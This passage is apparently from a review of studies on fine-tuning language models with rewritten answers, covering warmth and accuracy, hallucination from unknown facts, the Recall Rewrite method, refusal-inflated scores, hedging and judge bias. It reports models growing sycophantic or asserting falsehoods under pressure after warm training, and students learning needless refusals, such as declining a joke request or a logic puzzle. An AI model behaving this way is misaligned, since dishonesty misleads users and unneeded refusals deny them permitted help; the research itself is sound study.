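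Their main student model was Llama 3.2 1B. With suitable settings, training on 100 examples was enough to make more than 90% of its answers conversational, by a looser cutoff of 60. To check the content, they turned each answer and the expected answer into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured how similar the two were. Similarity rose after training in every condition, so they concluded that content quality had not declined.

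This measure could easily have missed a loss of accuracy. One question asks why a swimming pool closed and what remains there. The answer is that the owner's widow closed it in 1967, a year after his death, and that a historical marker now stands on the site. If a student gave the year as 1957, the similarity would probably hardly change, because nearly everything else in the answer would still match. The expected answers were also in the conversational style, so a student could raise its score by learning that style without getting any more facts right. In addition, a one-billion-parameter model probably never learned who closed the pool, so it had little accuracy to lose on such questions.

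Even with a better measure, the result would not contradict Ibrahim and colleagues, because the rephrased answer isn't warm in the way their warm rewrites are. The rephrased answer about the pool begins with "Well," and uses shorter sentences, but it doesn't comfort anyone or agree with anything, so in that respect it is more like the cold rewrites.

### Training on the answers without a rewrite

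*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious objection, which is that Ibrahim and colleagues never trained a model on the original answers. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues rebuilt the dataset as a larger set of 15,870 conversations and made three versions of it. One kept ChatGPT's answers unchanged, one used warm rewrites, and one used an adaptive tone that was direct for factual questions and warm only for emotional ones. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek R1 model of the same size on these versions.

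Averaging their published scores over the three students gives this picture:

| Training answers | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 56% | 64% | 66% |
| Original | 69% | 49% | 59% | 59% |
| Warm | 71% | 50% | 59% | 60% |
| Adaptive | 71% | 48% | 60% | 60% |

All three versions lowered scores by about six points, and tone made almost no difference. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between long, varied conversations and short test questions. The warm tone does not explain the loss in student models like these.

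The amount of training may explain why the cold students in the earlier study trained on the same kind of conversations with little or no loss. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and twice the learning rate, so their students probably changed more. They also used only small models. The one 8B model in the earlier study lost just 0.2 points on plain questions, so the two studies' results hardly differ on those questions for models of this size. Warmth seemed to do most harm on plain questions in the larger models, but neither study trained a larger model on the original answers.

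The tests differ as well. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for TruthfulQA and MedQA, and scored TriviaQA by exact match, which can mark a correct but chatty answer wrong. Their sycophancy test covered opinions on politics, philosophy and language research instead of facts. Before warm training, the models already agreed with the user about 95% of the time, so the training could make them almost no more agreeable.

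To test a smaller mismatch, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 4,803 questions that resembled those in the tests, either always warmly or in a tone suited to the task. Llama trained on the warm answers scored the same as before on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, so warmth doesn't have to reduce accuracy on plain questions.

The results on MASK, a test of honesty, were different. MASK pressures a model to argue for something false, for example by asking for an article proving that the Moon landing was a hoax, and checks whether the model contradicts its stated beliefs.

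| Training answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 31% | 68% |
| Warm | 27% | 22% | 55% |
| Tone suited to the task | 42% | 51% | 62% |

All three students trained on warm answers were less honest than they had been before training, and less honest than the students trained on mixed tones. So a model can stay accurate on ordinary questions while becoming more likely to assert what it would otherwise call false. This supports the account of a changed disposition more than the paper's title suggests. The evidence is limited because the test has only 125 prompts and each score is uncertain by about four points. The mixed-tone answers also included firm corrections of mistaken users, so they differed from the warm answers in substance as well as tone.

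Shi and colleagues also added emotional sentences to the questions. On average across sad, angry, happy and desperate users, this lowered the warm Llama student's TriviaQA score by 5 points, compared with 4 for the untrained model, and barely affected the student's TruthfulQA and MedQA scores. They saw no drop close to the 13 points that Llama 3.1 8B lost with sad users in the earlier study. But this test used the students trained on the 4,803 task-like answers. Nobody has yet repeated the sadness experiment with students trained on the original conversations, where a matched control would be most useful.

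### Warmth and correction in current models

Instructions can, to some extent, separate warmth from agreement. When Shi and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the warm system prompt from the earlier study, its TruthfulQA score fell from 74% to 58%. With a prompt that allowed warmth but put accuracy first and forbade agreeing with wrong claims, it scored 80%. GPT-4o mini's TruthfulQA score hardly changed with the warm prompt, but its TriviaQA score fell from 73% to 62%, perhaps partly because answers were scored by exact matching.

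Models released in 2026 still have trouble combining warmth with accuracy. *FIGS* (2026) tests eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in longer conversations. It scores sycophancy separately from coldness, which is a failure to acknowledge feelings that deserve it. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A prompt to prioritize accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven became colder. In a smaller trial with four models, two still became colder when the prompt explicitly allowed warmth.

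## Whether added detail and caveats make answers more truthful

A rewriter that adds detail may add facts the student model hasn't learned. Suppose it expands the answer "Oasis" with the city and year in which the band formed. If the student has already learned these facts, training only makes it more likely to state them. Otherwise, training still pushes it to write "1991", even though it has no basis for choosing that year over 1989 or 1993. The student can reduce the loss by memorizing the date, which doesn't help with other bands. It can also reduce the loss by learning to follow a band's name with a city and a year, and it will then do so even for bands it has learned little about.

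As Gudibande and colleagues warned, the student can therefore learn to make claims up even if every claim in the training data is true. The same reasoning applies to any rewriter that knows more than its student.

### Full answers and simplified ones

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of removing detail in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*. They had GPT-4 shorten the answers in the LIMA set to what was helpful and factual, leaving code, summaries and already concise answers unchanged. They trained one Llama 2 7B model on the original set and another on the shortened set. Four human evaluators then compared the two models' answers, looking up the factual claims.

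| Evaluators' finding | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both accurate, fuller answer preferred | 11.5% |
| Both accurate, with different information | 16.5% |
| Both completely inaccurate | 21.5% |
| Only the fuller answer invented facts, in order to go on longer | 32.5% |
| Only the fuller answer got the core facts wrong | 18% |

Many of the fuller answers started correctly and then introduced errors, as one would expect from a student model that has learned to keep adding detail. Asked about Einstein's major works after 1915, the student trained on full answers first listed a real paper on general relativity, then nonexistent papers on the quantum theory of the tritium, zinc and silver atoms.

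However, the evaluators had no category for cases in which only the simplified answer was wrong, and the five shares add up to 100%. Such a case appears in another printed example, where the student trained on full answers correctly blamed Apollo 13's failure on a ruptured oxygen tank, while the other student wrote that the spacecraft crashed into the water and left its crew paralyzed. The table therefore can't show how much more often the fuller answers were wrong. The evaluators also missed some errors. They classed one answer as accurate even though it dates the first Superman cartoon to August 1941, a month too early, and calls a 1996 television series a movie.

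GPT-4 Turbo's ratings are mixed. For students trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters, simplified answers raised factuality from 2.94 to 3.16 out of 5 and lowered depth from 2.17 to 2.08. The human evaluators compared students trained in the ordinary way, by adjusting all parameters. For those students, simplified answers lowered GPT-4 Turbo's average rating on information-seeking questions from 2.48 to 2.29, though this average includes depth and engagement as well as factuality.

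Some of the invented details came from the training set. Asked for the longest and shortest words in English, one student answered "Hooptown U.S.A." and "atom". The first is a nickname for Spokane, from a training answer that mentions the city's huge basketball tournament. The evaluators linked 87% of the made-up phrases they examined to training answers on similar ideas, compared with 14% for students trained with LoRA. Tracing a phrase to its cause involves some guesswork, but the difference is large. In the Hooptown example, the student repeated a memorized detail in the wrong place, which might happen even if it could already state every fact in its training answers before it was trained on them.

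### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, isolated the effect of training on unknown facts. They trained PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, on short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" Before training, they asked the model each question using ten different prompts, and for each prompt they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

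The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point, deleting the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had memorized everything, and the unknown facts had become clearly harmful. Gekhman and colleagues summarize the relationship with a regression:

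$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here *k* and *u* are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the set is unknown, a model should score about 40.6% when it has learned only the known half, and about 36.4% once it has learned the unknown half too.

They also trained the model on one kind of fact at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column covers only test questions the base model always got right.

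| Base model's answers to the training questions | All questions, best stopping point | All questions, 50 passes | Questions the base model always got right, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Never right | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

The last column shows that the model had become worse at using knowledge it already had. After 50 passes on unknown facts, it missed 44% of the questions that the base model had always got right. Learning to guess doesn't explain this alone, because a model that guesses when it lacks a fact should still answer correctly when it has one. The experiment could not have detected a greater willingness to guess, because the scoring treats a wrong answer and no answer alike.

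Developers can avoid most of this damage by stopping training early, but only if they track accuracy. Mehri and colleagues chose their checkpoints by win rate, which could keep rising while the student model's recall got worse.

Training worked best on facts that the model recalled some of the time. Added detail might therefore help a student if it consisted of such facts. But a rewriter such as GPT-4o mini can't identify them unless someone tests the student first.

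### Removing what the student can't recall

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, do test the student first. Their method, Recall Rewrite, works on ordinary instruction data in four steps:

1. GPT-5 mini splits a training answer into single claims. It sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions and simple inferences from the question.
2. For each remaining claim, it writes five differently worded questions. The base model answers each one twice, without seeing the training answer.
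3. GPT-5 mini compares the ten answers with the claim. The claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions produced a matching answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one.
4. GPT-5 mini rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, keeping its structure and style. If too little is left, it substitutes a refusal.

Requiring matches on two questions guards against a question that gives the answer away, and tolerating some contradictions allows for vague questions.

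Becker and colleagues applied Recall Rewrite to 3,467 answers that volunteers had written for the Open Assistant project, at a cost of about $44. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the process removed about a fifth of the claims that needed knowledge and turned 302 answers into refusals. It removes even true claims if the student model can't recall them. For example, one answer correctly put dark matter at about 85% of the matter in the universe, but all ten times the base model gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The rewrite dropped the number and kept the rest of the answer.

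They compared it with three other ways of keeping training answers within the student's knowledge. FLAME, which Sheng-Chieh Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces answers to factual questions with the base model's own answers. UNIT, which Tianyi Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025, deletes claims that the base model gives a low probability. Evidence Rewrite, which Becker and colleagues introduce, starts from the base model's answers, as FLAME does, but keeps only claims that Wikipedia supports.

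The tests were 500 biographies and WildHalu, a set of questions about 500 real people, places and things. A language model split each answer into claims, and another checked them against Wikipedia or search results. FActScore is the average share of an answer's checkable claims that the evidence supports. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B.

| Training answers | WildHalu, FActScore | WildHalu, refusals | Biographies, FActScore | Biographies, refusals | Biographies, supported claims |
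|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.4 | 2 | 34.1 | 4 | 5,061 |
| FLAME | 74.4 | 6 | 33.4 | 6 | 5,066 |
| UNIT | 79.4 | 0 | 43.1 | 3 | 5,043 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 78.3 | 1 | 39.9 | 6 | 3,663 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.1 | 55 | 76.4 | 252 | 2,561 |

FLAME probably failed because the base model's own answers contain mistakes, which the student then trains on. UNIT's gain is smaller than Recall Rewrite's but easier to interpret. Its student made almost as many supported claims about people as the original student did and hardly ever refused. The published percentages imply that unsupported claims fell from roughly 9,000 to 6,100. This is good evidence that removing unfamiliar detail from training answers can make a student more accurate without making it say fewer true things.

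### How refusals inflate the score

FActScore counts a refusal as fully supported, so a model that refused every question would score 100. If a model refuses *R* of *N* questions, and on average *s* percent of the claims in its other answers are supported, its score is

$$F = \frac{100\,R + s\,(N - R)}{N}$$

The 252 refusals on biographies contribute 50.4 of Recall Rewrite's 76.4 points. This implies a score of about 52% on the biographies it did write, compared with about 34% for the student trained on the original answers. Excluding the refusals reduces the gain over that student from 42 points to 19.

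Even 19 points overstates the improvement, because the Recall Rewrite student refused the hardest names. On the 248 biographies that both students wrote, the original student averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims, and the Recall Rewrite student averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false. The share of true claims rose from 49% to 56%. In the same comparison on WildHalu, it rose from 79% to 84%.

The refusals are still useful. For 224 of the 252 people, fewer than 40% of the original student's claims were true. The original student described one of them, the Danish archer Maja Jager, as a Swedish singer, and made 21 false claims about her and one true one. The refusals were less justified on WildHalu. For example, the Recall Rewrite student refused to describe the drug Lovenox, although all 21 of the original student's claims about it were correct.

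When the new student did guess, it was no more reliable than the original. It made 15 false claims about the Pokémon Glaceon, including that Glaceon has wings, while the original student made four.

### Changing only the share of known claims

Recall Rewrite removes claims and adds refusals at the same time, so the main comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. Becker and colleagues therefore trained three students on the same questions, each with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. They varied only which knowledge-based claims they left in the answers.

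| Known claims in training answers | WildHalu, claims supported | WildHalu, refusals | Biographies, claims supported | Biographies, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 97 | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 45 | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 22 | 39.1% | 4 |

The percentages exclude refusals, so counting refusals as correct can't explain the difference. All three students were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one trained entirely on known claims refused often on biographies. This is probably because a student learns when to refuse only if its other training answers stay within what it knows. If those answers also state facts it doesn't know, it has no consistent boundary to learn.

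The results for 50% and 0% are nearly the same, so the harm does not rise steadily with the share of unknown claims. The training answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims when all were known and 12.6 when none were. The student trained on the longest answers was the most accurate, which suggests that the harm comes from unfamiliar detail rather than detail in general. The experiment used one base model and one dataset.

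FActScore also depends heavily on the number of refusals in the training data, which has nothing to do with which claims the ordinary answers contain. When Becker and colleagues used the same filter for claims but kept only 100 refusals instead of 302, the student refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and its FActScore fell from 76.4 to 49.7.

Recall Rewrite raised the biography score of OLMo 3 7B, another base model, from 35.2 to 56.6, while refusals rose from 3 to 120. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B refused to write 243 biographies, about as many as the Recall Rewrite student, but made 6,100 supported claims in the rest, more than twice as many as the student. A model can therefore be cautious without saying so little, although the training of Alibaba's model differed in many other ways.

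Recall Rewrite adds no facts, so its student can't have gained knowledge from the rewriting. The rewriting mainly changes which claims the student makes. Becker and colleagues contrast their approach with *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), which attributes hallucinations to interference between new facts and those the model already stores, and limits how much training can disturb the stored ones. Interference fits the collapse on familiar questions in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, while a learned habit of answering whether or not the model knows the answer fits the refusal results better, though both may occur in the same student.

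The filter may also remove some useful material. Calderon and colleagues found that large models store many facts they can't recall when they answer directly. Recall Rewrite treats such a fact as unknown if the base model fails questions about it, although training on it might have made it easier to recall.

### A hedge and a disclaimer

Some caveats rewriters add are factual claims, which can help or harm like any other added detail. A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" is informative only if the student uses it mostly when it is likely to be wrong. A stock disclaimer such as "consult a professional" can be good advice, but if it follows every medical answer, readers can't use it to decide which answers to doubt.

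Here are three invented students that each answer 100 questions and get 60 right.

| Student | Hedged answers that are right | Plain answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges when it is likely to be wrong | 12 of 40 | 48 of 60 |
| Hedges at random | 24 of 40 | 36 of 60 |
| Hedges every answer | 60 of 100 | – |

Calibration measures how well stated confidence matches accuracy. A common measure, expected calibration error, groups a model's *N* answers by confidence and averages the mismatch:

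$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

where *n*_b is the number of answers in group *b*. Suppose readers take a hedged answer to have a 30% chance of being right and a plain one 80%. The error is then zero for the first student, 24 points for the student that hedges at random and 30 for the one that always hedges.

Calibration alone is not enough, though. If readers learned that the third student's hedged answers were right 60% of the time, its calibration error would also fall to zero, but readers still couldn't tell which answers to check. So a study of caveats should report accuracy separately for hedged and plain answers.

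A rewriter will struggle to add informative hedges. GPT-4o mini can hedge where a topic seems uncertain or its own knowledge is limited, but a smaller student will be unsure about many things that GPT-4o mini states plainly. The student may learn a rough rule, such as hedging about obscure people. To learn more than that, it needs training answers that hedge on the facts it can't recall. The ten test answers per claim in Recall Rewrite could help identify those facts, but Becker and colleagues use them to delete claims rather than hedge them.

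A student's refusals give some idea of how well it can learn to express uncertainty. The student refused 66% of questions about invented concepts, up from 44%. But the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 79% to 71%, because it also refused more questions that had an answer.

The student partly learned a stock phrase. On IFEval, the test with checkable instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts on the grounds that it had insufficient information, including a request for a joke about a man who works at the tax office. GPT-5 mini had made similar mistakes in the training data, replacing answers to requests such as "Tell me a funny joke!" with refusals. It had even refused a simple logic puzzle about pizza after removing no claims from the answer. The student's 30 refusals account for its entire drop on IFEval, from 57.5% to 54.3%.

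Neither Mehri and colleagues nor *Reformatted Alignment* compared student models whose training answers differed only in their caveats, so their results can't show whether the caveats made the models more truthful, better calibrated or just more cautious in tone.

### How judges score a hedged answer

A student that learned to hedge in the right places might still score lower. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with 2,000 answers to factual questions that people had marked right or wrong. GPT-4o added phrases of confidence or doubt without changing the facts, and human annotators corrected unnatural wording. The judges were given a reference answer and only had to decide whether each answer was correct.

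The table shows how often two of the judges accepted answers written by GPT-4.

| Judge | Right answers, plain | Right answers, confident | Right answers, hedged | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong answers, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |

The smaller judge rejected about half of the correct answers once they contained a hedge. It also rejected more of the wrong ones, so it seems to have treated hedging as a sign of error. The judges were given the correct answer, so they didn't need this clue, though it can be a sensible one for a judge that doesn't know the answer. The larger judge was much less affected, and human judges based their decisions on correctness.

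The researchers also had models judge pairs of answers, with a correct one in each pair. Most of the five judges, which included GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, were biased against hedges. When the researchers added hedges to a stronger model's answers, more than 30% of the judges' preferences switched to a weaker model's answers. All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, and the effect was smaller in larger models, so current judges may do better.

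GPT-4 Turbo also judged REFED's students on AlpacaEval. A student that hedged honestly would probably have lost comparisons there to one that stated the same facts without hedging. The bias can also affect correctness benchmarks if a small model marks the answers. A student that has learned to write "I'm not sure, but it was Oasis" could then appear less accurate than before, even though it still names the right band.
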